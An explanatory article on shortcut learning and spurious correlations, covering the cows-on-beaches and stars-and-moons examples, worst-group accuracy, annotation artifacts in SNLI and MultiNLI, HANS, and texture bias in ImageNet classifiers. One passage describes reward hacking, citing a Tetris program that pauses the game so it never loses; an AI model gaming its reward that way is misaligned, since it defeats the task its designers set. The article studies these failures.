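# Shortcut Learning and Spurious Correlations in Deep Networks

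## What shortcut learning is and three explanations for it

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system solves its training task using a rule its designers did not intend. The rule works on data like the training data but fails on other data where the intended rule would still work. Researchers study shortcut learning mostly in deep neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current image and language software. They also call it spurious correlation, dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, though these terms differ slightly in meaning.

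The usual example of shortcut learning is a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image labeller in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. It labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For two pictures of cows by the sea, "cow" was not among the top five labels. One picture got labels such as "water" and "beach" but no animal, while the other's labels included "mammal". The likely reason is that most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network that detects grass will be right about cows most of the time. Three photographs are not enough to prove that this service worked that way, and Beery and colleagues offered them as an illustration.

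### What a network learns from

An image classifier is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers collect pictures, label each one (as "cow" or "camel", for example), and run an algorithm that gradually adjusts the parameters until the formula gives the right label for most of this training set. A feature is any property of a picture that the output can depend on, such as an outline, a patch of green, or the brightness of one corner. A label doesn't include the reason it is correct. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many formulas fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

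Developers normally test a network on a random share of the pictures that they set aside before training. This is an in-distribution test. Both sets of pictures were collected the same way, so they share the same correlations. If 95% of the training cows stand on grass, so do about 95% of the test cows, and a network that detects grass instead of cows passes. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as cows on beaches, and only this kind of test can distinguish a network that detects cows from one that detects grass.

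### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used a toy task to define shortcut learning more precisely. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always at the top left or bottom right. They then sorted the rules a network might learn into four sets, each contained in the one before.

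The widest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. The rule "answer *star* if there is a white pixel" belongs only to this set, because it fails on the training pictures, where both shapes contain white pixels.

It contains the rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these rules overfit, which means they depend on accidental details of individual pictures. The extreme case would be a table of memorised pictures. A rule that overfits fails on new pictures, even ones from the same source.

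An even smaller set of rules also passes an in-distribution test. The toy task has at least three such rules, since a network could go by shape, by size (the moons are smaller, so counting white pixels works) or by position. All three give the right answers on the training pictures and on new pictures made in the same way, so no amount of in-distribution testing will tell them apart.

Innermost is the intended rule, which here is shape. It keeps working when someone moves or resizes the objects.

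The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance on test pictures that broke the link between position and shape. Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. So the training data alone did not determine which rule the network learned. Inductive bias is everything besides the data that decides between rules that fit the data equally well, and it includes the network's design.

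Shortcut learning is harder to detect than overfitting. Ordinary testing reveals overfitting, but a network that relies on a shortcut passes the test, and more test pictures of the same kind only make its good score look more reliable. The network also generalises, in that it applies what it learned to pictures it never saw. Geirhos and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to generalise "in the intended direction". One of their examples is a network whose rule carries over to images that no person would call guitars, so that it labels an abstract pattern of curves and lines "guitar" with high certainty.

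### Who decides what was intended

*Shortcuts*, a plain-language article in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, argues that position and shape are both valid solutions to the stars-and-moons task as given, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape. People prefer shape because they already have an idea of what a star is.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Bell and Wang show why this doesn't match the way machine-learning researchers use the word. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, yet a model that predicted tides from brightness might do fairly well, and few people would call that a bug. Of the 287 papers Bell and Wang reviewed on the subject, only 12 used a causal definition. The most common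 objection, in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails to hold on new data. Other objections were that the cue was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it did harm (80), and that a human would not use it (53). A paper could count under more than one objection.

The most common of these complaints, that shortcuts fail when the data changes, is incomplete. Every rule fails under some change in the data, so we have to specify which changes matter. For example, a classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them is only a small problem for a farmer whose cows never leave Alpine pastures.

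Attempts at a formal definition keep running into this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, at least keeps two things apart: its definitions treat the spurious correlation as what underlies the shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) goes further and compares training with deployment. It splits the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part and requires, for the target $y$, that

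$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in deployment.}$$

Under this definition, the spurious part adds information about the answer that the core part lacks during training, but adds none in deployment. The definition fits a photograph in which a fence half hides the cow, because the outline leaves some doubt and the grass helps resolve it. Taken literally, though, it excludes the stars and moons example, where the network used position even though shape completely determined the answer and position added no information, even in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) is probably right that the field still has no agreed formal definition.

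### Why an average can mislead

A common way to measure the damage from shortcut learning is to split the test set into groups. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines each group as a combination of a class and a value of the spurious attribute, so two animals and two backgrounds give four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

Suppose a cow-or-camel classifier gets these results on 1,000 test pictures (the numbers are invented):

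| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cows on grass | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| Camels on sand | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| Camels on grass | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Cows on sand | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Average accuracy is 95%, but worst-group accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. The failure barely lowers the average because cows on sand make up only 8% of the test set. Worst-group accuracy can also fall below chance. A classifier that used only the background would still average 90% here, with 0% on both of the unusual groups.

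The measure can detect reliance on a cue, such as the background, only if someone already suspects that cue and records it for every test picture. Otherwise the pictures are not grouped by the cue, and relying on it does not lower the score.

### A horse and some rats

Psychologists met the same problem long before computer scientists did. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. A commission of 13 people looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He was responding to a slight tension in the questioner's face and posture, which eased at the correct tap. Von Osten did not know he was giving a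 signal. Pfungst had in effect run an out-of-distribution test, because in ordinary shows the questioner was always visible and knew the answer.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart similar colours, even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were actually smelling the paint on the walls, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story rests on a personal communication about events some decades old, so Clever Hans is better evidence.

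### Three places to put the blame

A network can learn to identify cows by the grass around them instead of by the animals themselves. Researchers have attributed this to the kind of learning, the amount of data networks need, and the datasets.

**Correlational learning.** Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of cause and effect, made the most forceful version of this case in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). He ranks questions on three levels. The lowest is association, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste tends to buy floss. The next is intervention, such as what happens to sales if the shop doubles the price. The highest is counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if the shop had acted differently. Past sales records can answer the first question but not the second, because earlier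 price changes happened for other reasons and customers may react differently to a new one. Pearl writes the first kind of quantity as $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ when one observes $x$, and the second as $P(y \mid do(x))$, the probability of $y$ when one sets $x$ by force. He argues that the second cannot be derived from passive observation alone, however large the dataset.

Observation shows that grass and the label "cow" go together, but it doesn't show whether the label should change if someone replaced the grass around the cow with sand. Pearl concludes that robustness to changed conditions needs a causal model of the environment. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. The number of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe, but only as long as nobody interferes with the storks. *From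 Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) uses the example of a cow on a beach to argue that "all bets are off" once test data stop coming from the training distribution.

This explanation's prediction that no passively collected dataset cures the problem is too strong as it stands, and some of the reasons come from its own supporters. Schölkopf and colleagues describe data that is passively observed but gathered under shifting conditions, such as photographs from many farms, coasts and deserts. The link between cows and grass varies from place to place, but the link between cows and cow-shaped outlines doesn't, so a method that keeps only the stable links could recover part of what an experiment would give. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) objects more broadly that statistical learning often assumes one fixed distribution but doesn't have to.

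Pearl has made concessions too. Pearl told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that ChatGPT was a reason to re-examine the proof, because text can contain causal information that people have already worked out. In another interview, *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl told Peterman about a narrower test, in which the system gets raw data on patients and smoking, with no articles to read, to see what it finds. The argument therefore applies most strongly to networks that learn from pixels and a label, and much less to networks that learn from what people have written about causes.

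**Dependence on large amounts of data.** Another possibility is that networks need so many examples of everything that they do badly wherever examples are scarce. Beery and colleagues come close to this view. They note that learning algorithms need far more data than people do, and suspect that the algorithms rely mostly on rote pattern-matching where a person would form a concept of the animal. If this explanation is right, networks should fail most often on the cases their training data covers least. They would fail to recognize cows on beaches because few training pictures show them. Adding a few thousand such pictures would fix this, but the networks would still fail on cows in snow until pictures of those were added too. Misleading cues would have no special role, so a rare camera angle that points to no wrong answer should do as much harm as an equally rare background that does.

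Geirhos and colleagues doubt that more data helps, since large and varied datasets still contain systematic biases. This is a fair objection to the hope that size alone will prevent shortcut learning. It is a weaker objection to the coverage idea, because a dataset ten times as large, from the same source, also contains ten times as many images of cows on beaches.

**Dataset design.** The last explanation is that the people who assemble the data are at fault. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros called for a battle against dataset bias after training simple classifiers to identify which of several well-known collections a picture came from. The classifiers did better than chance, which should have been nearly impossible if the collections were fair samples of the visual world. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the experiment with modern networks and three large, supposedly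 more diverse collections. The networks identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. So the collections still differ in ways that networks can reliably detect, but this doesn't show that a cow classifier trained on them would use those differences to find cows. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) still describes dataset bias as a significant challenge.

The Gradient article is close to this position. It traces shortcuts to the gap between what people think a task requires and what it actually rewards. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was meant to require object recognition, but the background or texture is often enough to predict the label. If design is at fault, better data collection should remove the failures. For example, if cows are photographed as often on sand as on grass, a rule that uses grass no longer gains any accuracy.

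These accounts overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. Balancing the backgrounds is a kind of intervention, because someone decided, from knowledge that was not in the pictures, that the background shouldn't matter. Pearl could cite its success as evidence for causal models. The accounts differ on cues that nobody thought to balance and on conditions absent from the training data.

| Change to the cow data | Correlational learning at fault | Data dependence at fault | Dataset design at fault |
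| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times as many pictures from the same source | Cows on sand still fail | Cows on sand improve | Cows on sand still fail |
| Equal numbers on grass and on sand | Sand works, and another uncontrolled cue takes over | Sand works | Sand works |
| A test on snow, absent from training | Fails | Fails | Works, if the collection truly separated animal from background |

Geirhos and colleagues hold that the data makes a shortcut possible, and that the network's architecture, the training objective and the optimisation method help determine whether the network learns it. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, likewise list artifacts in the data, missing causal supervision and in-distribution test splits as causes. It is more sensible to ask how much each explanation accounts for than to choose one.

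### What hangs on the answer

In 2018, Pearl concluded from the causal argument that systems which learn only by association cannot be the basis for human-level AI. If he is right, brittleness is a sign of a limit that bigger models of the same kind will not overcome. If the datasets are at fault, there is no such limit, and each shortcut developers remove makes the system more capable.

The same disagreement appears in arguments about danger. Talking to Mackenzie in 2023, Pearl wondered whether ChatGPT's weakness might be a blessing that kept people safe from something worse. Pearl told Peterman that the worrying machine would be a robot with a child's curiosity and urge to control its surroundings, since those surroundings include people. Acting on the world to see what happens is also how a learner gets beyond passive data, so on Pearl's account the ability that overcomes the limitation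 also creates the danger.

Weak systems can also do harm if people trust them. One X-ray model that seemed to detect pneumonia had largely learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. Geirhos and colleagues also count reward hacking as shortcut learning. In reward hacking, a program earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In their example, a program meant to learn Tetris learned to pause the game so that it could never lose. Greater skill does not obviously prevent such failures, because a better search for high reward also finds more loopholes. The Gradient article similarly predicted that image models would exploit ever subtler shortcuts as they improved, and that the tests would have to keep changing to catch them.

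## Giveaway words and missing inputs in language datasets

Shortcuts are easier to look for in language than in photographs, because many language tasks have two-part inputs and a researcher can delete one part. The best-studied task of this kind is natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. If the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" is true, then "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so the pair is labeled entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so it is labeled neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is labeled a contradiction. The task appealed to researchers because it seemed impossible to do well without understanding both sentences.

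### How crowd workers wrote the sentences

The dogs come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). About 2,500 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as earlier datasets of the kind. Other workers then relabelled about a tenth of the pairs, and in 98% of these at least three of the five labels agreed, so the labels are mostly right and SNLI's problems have a different cause.

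Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same method to build a more varied successor, MultiNLI. Its 433,000 pairs have premises from ten kinds of English, including fiction, telephone calls and travel guides, and 387 people wrote the hypotheses. MultiNLI has a "matched" test set, with the same kinds of text as the training data, and a "mismatched" one, with the five kinds that appear only in the test data.

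### Guessing the label without the premise

A hypothesis on its own has no correct label, because a sentence like "The man is sleeping" contradicts some premises and follows from others. A model given only hypotheses should therefore do no better than the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the most common label. A partial-input test checks this by training a new model on part of the input and testing it on the same part.

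Two groups ran the test on SNLI and MultiNLI in 2018. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network that reads the words in order. (Their MultiNLI scores are for the development set, which developers use for tuning.)

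| Dataset | Majority class | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The simple classifier did almost as well as the network, so most of the signal must be in individual words and short phrases. The scores also barely fall on the mismatched set. Its subject matter is out-of-distribution, but workers wrote its hypotheses under much the same instructions and apparently with the same habits.

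To find the giveaway words, Poliak and colleagues computed for each word $w$ and label $l$

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)},$$

the share of the hypotheses containing the word that carry the label. In SNLI, 88% of the 108 hypotheses with "sleeping" were contradictions, and so were all 52 with "Nobody". "Tall" went with neutral 93% of the time and "instrument" with entailment 90% of the time. Gururangan and colleagues found similar words with a related statistic, including "outdoors" and "animal" for entailment, "because" and "favorite" for neutral, and "cat" for contradiction. Even the most telling words are fairly rare, so the classifier must be combining many weak cues.

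Hypothesis length is another cue. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more are neutral.

A worker paid per task could easily produce these patterns. Captions mostly describe people doing things, and "sleeping" contradicts nearly any activity. Many of the photos show dogs, so a worker can contradict their captions by mentioning cats. To write something that might be true, a worker can add a detail that the caption leaves open, such as an adjective or a purpose, which makes the sentence longer. To write something that must be true, the worker can change "guitar" to "instrument" or just delete words. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts.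 They suspect that the instructions made them worse, because the instructions' example about dogs has "animals" and "outdoors" in its entailed sentence and a purpose ("to catch a stick") in its neutral one. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by collecting data with a different example.

Poliak and colleagues tested eight more datasets, and the results mostly support the idea that the cues come from how people wrote the hypotheses. Hypothesis-only models beat the majority-class baseline on six of the ten datasets, with the largest relative gains on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. On three of the five datasets for which people only judged existing pairs, the models did no better than the baseline.

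The main exception is a dataset that software generated from older linguistic annotations. A hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on it, above the best published result for models that saw both sentences. Many of its hypotheses are claims that something in the premise was sentient, and a model can predict that "experts" were and "the campaign" wasn't. A good system should have this knowledge about the world, so a high score on a partial-input test doesn't always mean that the dataset's makers left a flaw in it.

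### Whether models with both sentences use the same cues

The hypothesis-only models did not receive the premise, so they could use only the hypothesis. A model that receives both sentences might have learned the task properly.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models that read both sentences rely on these artifacts. They split the test sets into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three leading models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models "rely heavily" on artifacts. But a model that used only the classifier's cues would score 0% on the hard part, since the classifier got all of those examples wrong. The hard examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts. The gap suggests some reliance on artifacts, but the 72.7%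 score is also good evidence that the model was using the premise.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran a more direct test. They picked examples that a model could solve from the giveaway words, kept the hypothesis unchanged, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. For instance, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts the original premise, in which she walks it through a green field. In the rewritten premise, she rides the ox across the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer and be wrong every time.

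They edited 300 SNLI examples in this way, 50 for each possible change of label, and tested RoBERTa on them, a widely used language model they had trained on ordinary SNLI data. It labeled between 76% and 90% correctly for five of the six changes, but only 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. Neutral hypotheses are the ones with added details and purposes, so the model may have relied on that cue more than on the premise, though 50 examples are not many.

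Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea and got less reassuring results. They replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should now change its answer. Models trained on RTE, an older and smaller inference dataset, changed their answer at least 97% of the time, but those trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time, depending on the model.

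The strength of a cue in the data did not predict how much models used it. SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, also has strong partial-input cues, yet models trained on it changed their answers at least 97% of the time. Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI because its captions are so alike that two random ones often conflict. So their result doesn't contradict Srikanth and Rudinger's, which came from SNLI and a related dataset.

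Elazar and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3, an early large language model that can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. With no examples, it changed its answer for 92.9% of the swapped MultiNLI premises. With nine examples, the figure fell to 62.0%, even though accuracy on the ordinary test rose. They suggest that the model may have memorised test items during training, but memorisation would explain a low figure better than it would explain a drop as examples are added.

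A dataset can still contain shortcuts when partial-input models score poorly on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with an artificial version of SNLI. They made three copies of every example, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on this dataset, because each hypothesis appears equally often with all three labels, but a model that sees the premise can read the label directly from it. In another version, they split a code for the label between the premise and the hypothesis, so that neither sentence revealed the label alone.

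Real data has milder cases. On the original SNLI, their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, which means it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. It correctly answered "contradiction" when given "camera" and "The young boy is crying", most likely because people in captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling at it. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, likewise warns that partial-input scores near chance don't guarantee that a dataset is free of cues.

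### When the hypothesis repeats the premise

No partial-input test can detect word overlap, an obvious cue, because measuring it takes both sentences. The random-premise test also misses it, since two unrelated sentences share few words.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set called HANS to check for three rules they guessed a model might have learned. They wrote templates that generate pairs of sentences, each with a premise and a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise. For each rule, half the pairs agree with it and half break it. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a Google language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text.

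| The rule predicts entailment if the hypothesis is | A pair on which the rule is wrong | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
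| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. The other three models scored even lower than BERT on most of the pairs that break the rules, often close to 0%. Larger pretrained models have since scored higher.

BERT was nearly always right on one half of HANS and nearly always wrong on the other, as the rules predict. If the sentences had merely been too hard for it, it should have scored near 50%, the rate for guessing, on both halves. A weakness of HANS is that it has no pairs without overlap, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, odd sentence about doctors and actors would get the same scores. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the models' behavior was consistent with the rules.

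The sentences are not too hard for people, although they are harder than those in MultiNLI. Crowd workers got 76% right, and three trained linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they were probably not using the overlap rules.

### Arguments and the word "not"

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, started from a result that looked too good. In the dataset they studied, a system reads a claim and a reason, and picks which of two further statements, called warrants, makes the reason support the claim. For example:

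- **Claim:** Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- **Reason:** People can choose not to use Google.
- **Correct warrant:** Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
- **Wrong warrant:** All other search engines redirect to Google.

BERT's best run scored 77%, only about three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT knew enough about monopolies and search engines to do this well, so they looked for cues. In 64% of the items, the word "not" appeared in just one of the two warrants, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. They then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run still scored 71%.

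"Not" pointed to the right warrant only 52% of the time on the test items, so BERT must have used other cues too. Niven and Kao found several, including "is", "do" and "are". They also found that BERT depended on "not" less than simpler models did, and had apparently learned when to disregard it. They took this as a sign that stronger models use subtler cues.

Niven and Kao then balanced the cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim reversed. If the claim in the example becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the other warrant becomes the correct one. Each warrant was now right once and wrong once, so the warrants alone could not give away the answer. BERT, trained on the original items, scored 53% at best on the new test and 50% on average.

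They concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". This seems right for what BERT learned from this dataset, but the dataset had only 1,210 training items, and BERT failed to train at all in 5 of 20 runs. The result is weak evidence of what BERT could have learned from more and better data. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, had concluded from the failure of simpler models that nobody could solve the task just by looking at words or phrases.

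HANS and the balanced argument test give different kinds of evidence. On the half of HANS where the rule is wrong, a model that follows it scores near 0%, and a score that low identifies the rule. In the balanced argument test, the cues point to each answer equally often. BERT's 50% score there shows that it had no better way to choose an answer, but doesn't identify the cue it was using.

### Missing examples or a missing ability

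A model can fail a counterexample test because its training data had too few relevant examples, even if it could easily have learned the right rule with more. McCoy and colleagues found that, of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, 2,158 fit the word-overlap rule and only 261 break it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model could handle these with a separate rule about negation. So training on MultiNLI does very little to discourage the overlap rule.

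To test this explanation, they added 30,000 pairs made from the HANS templates to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%, and kept the test sentences out. BERT's scores rose to 100% in every category. BERT was therefore able to learn the distinctions, but it may have done so by learning the templates rather than grammar.

They therefore left some templates out of the added data and tested BERT on those. In one of them, the hypothesis swaps the subject and object of the premise ("The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators"). BERT's accuracy on this template rose from 0% to 100%. In another, the premise is a passive sentence that does entail the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". Here accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained passive premises that did not entail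 their hypotheses, and BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from them, that a passive premise means no entailment.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned this kind of retraining into a general method in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They take a model that fails a challenge test, train it briefly on a few examples from that test, and check whether the gap between its scores on the original and challenge tests closes without hurting its original score. If it does, the original dataset probably lacked examples of that kind. If the gap remains, the problem is probably in the model itself.

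They tried this on challenge sets that other researchers had made by altering MultiNLI pairs. One set adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, to see whether the word "not" pushes a model towards "contradiction". Another adds "and true is true", which makes the two sentences overlap less. On both sets, one model, ESIM, closed more than 90% of the gap with a hundred examples. Extra examples hardly helped with spelling mistakes. A gap also remained for premises padded with irrelevant words, though for ESIM it was only 2.5 points to begin with.

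A closed gap needs checking too. ESIM closed the gap on a challenge set about numbers after training on 100 examples, far too few to teach arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could correctly label more than 80% of the set. For example, 35% of its hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. ESIM's score on the original test also fell substantially, which is a warning sign in their method.

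Much of the problem in these language datasets comes from the data. Workers' habits created the cues, MultiNLI had few counterexamples, and adding counterexamples fixed the failures they covered. BERT also does well on tests that require telling a sentence's subject from its object, so it probably didn't score 0% on swapped subjects and objects because it lacked that information. But the results on passive sentences fit the correlational account's prediction that once designers balance one cue, another will take its place. The model's design also matters. SPINN, a network that receives each sentence's grammatical structure along with its words, scored 11% at rejecting the grammatical-unit rule, while two other networks trained on the same MultiNLI data scored 3% and 1%. That advantage is small, and 11% is still far below chance.

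### Newer datasets and tests of AI agents

In some later inference datasets, the label is harder to guess from the hypothesis alone. Elazar and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label by 7.4 points on WANLI, a dataset from 2022, compared with about 26 points on MultiNLI.

The same flaw has turned up in newer benchmarks that test whether a model can find the step that made an AI agent's run fail. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined 14 sets of runs from five such benchmarks, using rules based only on a step's position, such as "always pick the last step".

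Only 11.1% of the failed runs from the τ-bench benchmark had a decisive step that replaying the run could verify. For the rest, the official answer was a labelling convention. Where few failures have a real decisive step, the labelled step is nearly always the point at which the agent gave up, so always choosing the last step nearly always matches the label. On the verified failures alone, positional rules did little better than chance. This defect is worse than SNLI's, because SNLI's labels were correct.

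*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) addresses the older question of whether models use a cue that exists. Its test moves one cue in the record of a failed run and leaves the actual error where it was. If the model's answer changes, the cue must be the reason. The test also measures accuracy, because a model that depends on the cue might get worse at finding the error without following the cue to its new position.

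## Shape and texture experiments in image recognition

A photograph is harder to separate into parts than a pair of sentences. Researchers testing whether a network recognises a cat by its outline or its fur can't simply delete the fur, because the same pixels make up both. They alter the pictures instead, and much of the argument since 2018 has been about what those alterations actually change.

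Networks still recognised pictures after researchers destroyed the overall layout and kept only the texture, and they did badly on sketches, which have shape but hardly any texture. These results didn't fit the usual view at the time, which was that networks build up shapes in stages. In that view, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into wheels and windows, and the last layers combine those into cars.

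### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used the same pictures to test people and four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet. People did much better than the networks on silhouettes and edge drawings. But the networks had learned only from photographs, so any unfamiliar kind of picture might have lowered their accuracy, whether or not they used shape.

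The main experiment was therefore a cue-conflict test, in which shape and texture point to different answers in a picture that still looks somewhat like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues made the pictures by style transfer, which takes the layout from one picture and the surface from another. The method runs both pictures through a trained network and records how strongly each of the network's features responds at each position. It then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the responses roughly match the first picture's, position by position, which keeps the outlines in place. At the same time, it matches a summary of the second picture's responses,

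$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk},$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $k$. The sum runs over all positions, so $G$ records which features occur together but not where. Matching it reproduces the look of elephant skin without the outline of the elephant.

The best-known example is a photograph of a tabby cat altered to have the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

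The full set had 1,280 such pictures, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures in 16 everyday categories. Geirhos and colleagues used only object and texture pictures that all four networks had classified correctly. People saw each conflict picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The noise limits how long the brain can process the picture, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process it in a single pass. The researchers told people that there was no right or wrong answer.

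The score is called shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give figures for a ResNet-50 that show how the count works. For every 1,000 conflict pictures, 117 of its answers matched the shape and 484 matched the texture, so its shape bias was 117 / (117 + 484), or 19.5%. The other 399 answers matched neither and do not enter the score.

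People had a shape bias of 95.9% in the original experiment. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

### Retraining on painted photographs

To find out whether the training data caused this, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every photograph was re-rendered in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that shape still predicted the label but texture no longer did. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used to make the test pictures, because otherwise a retrained network might have done well just by adapting to that method's quirks.

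They also trained BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 that process a picture only as a collection of small patches and can't use the arrangement of distant parts. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on stylised | Trained and tested on stylised | Trained on stylised, tested on ImageNet |
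| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |
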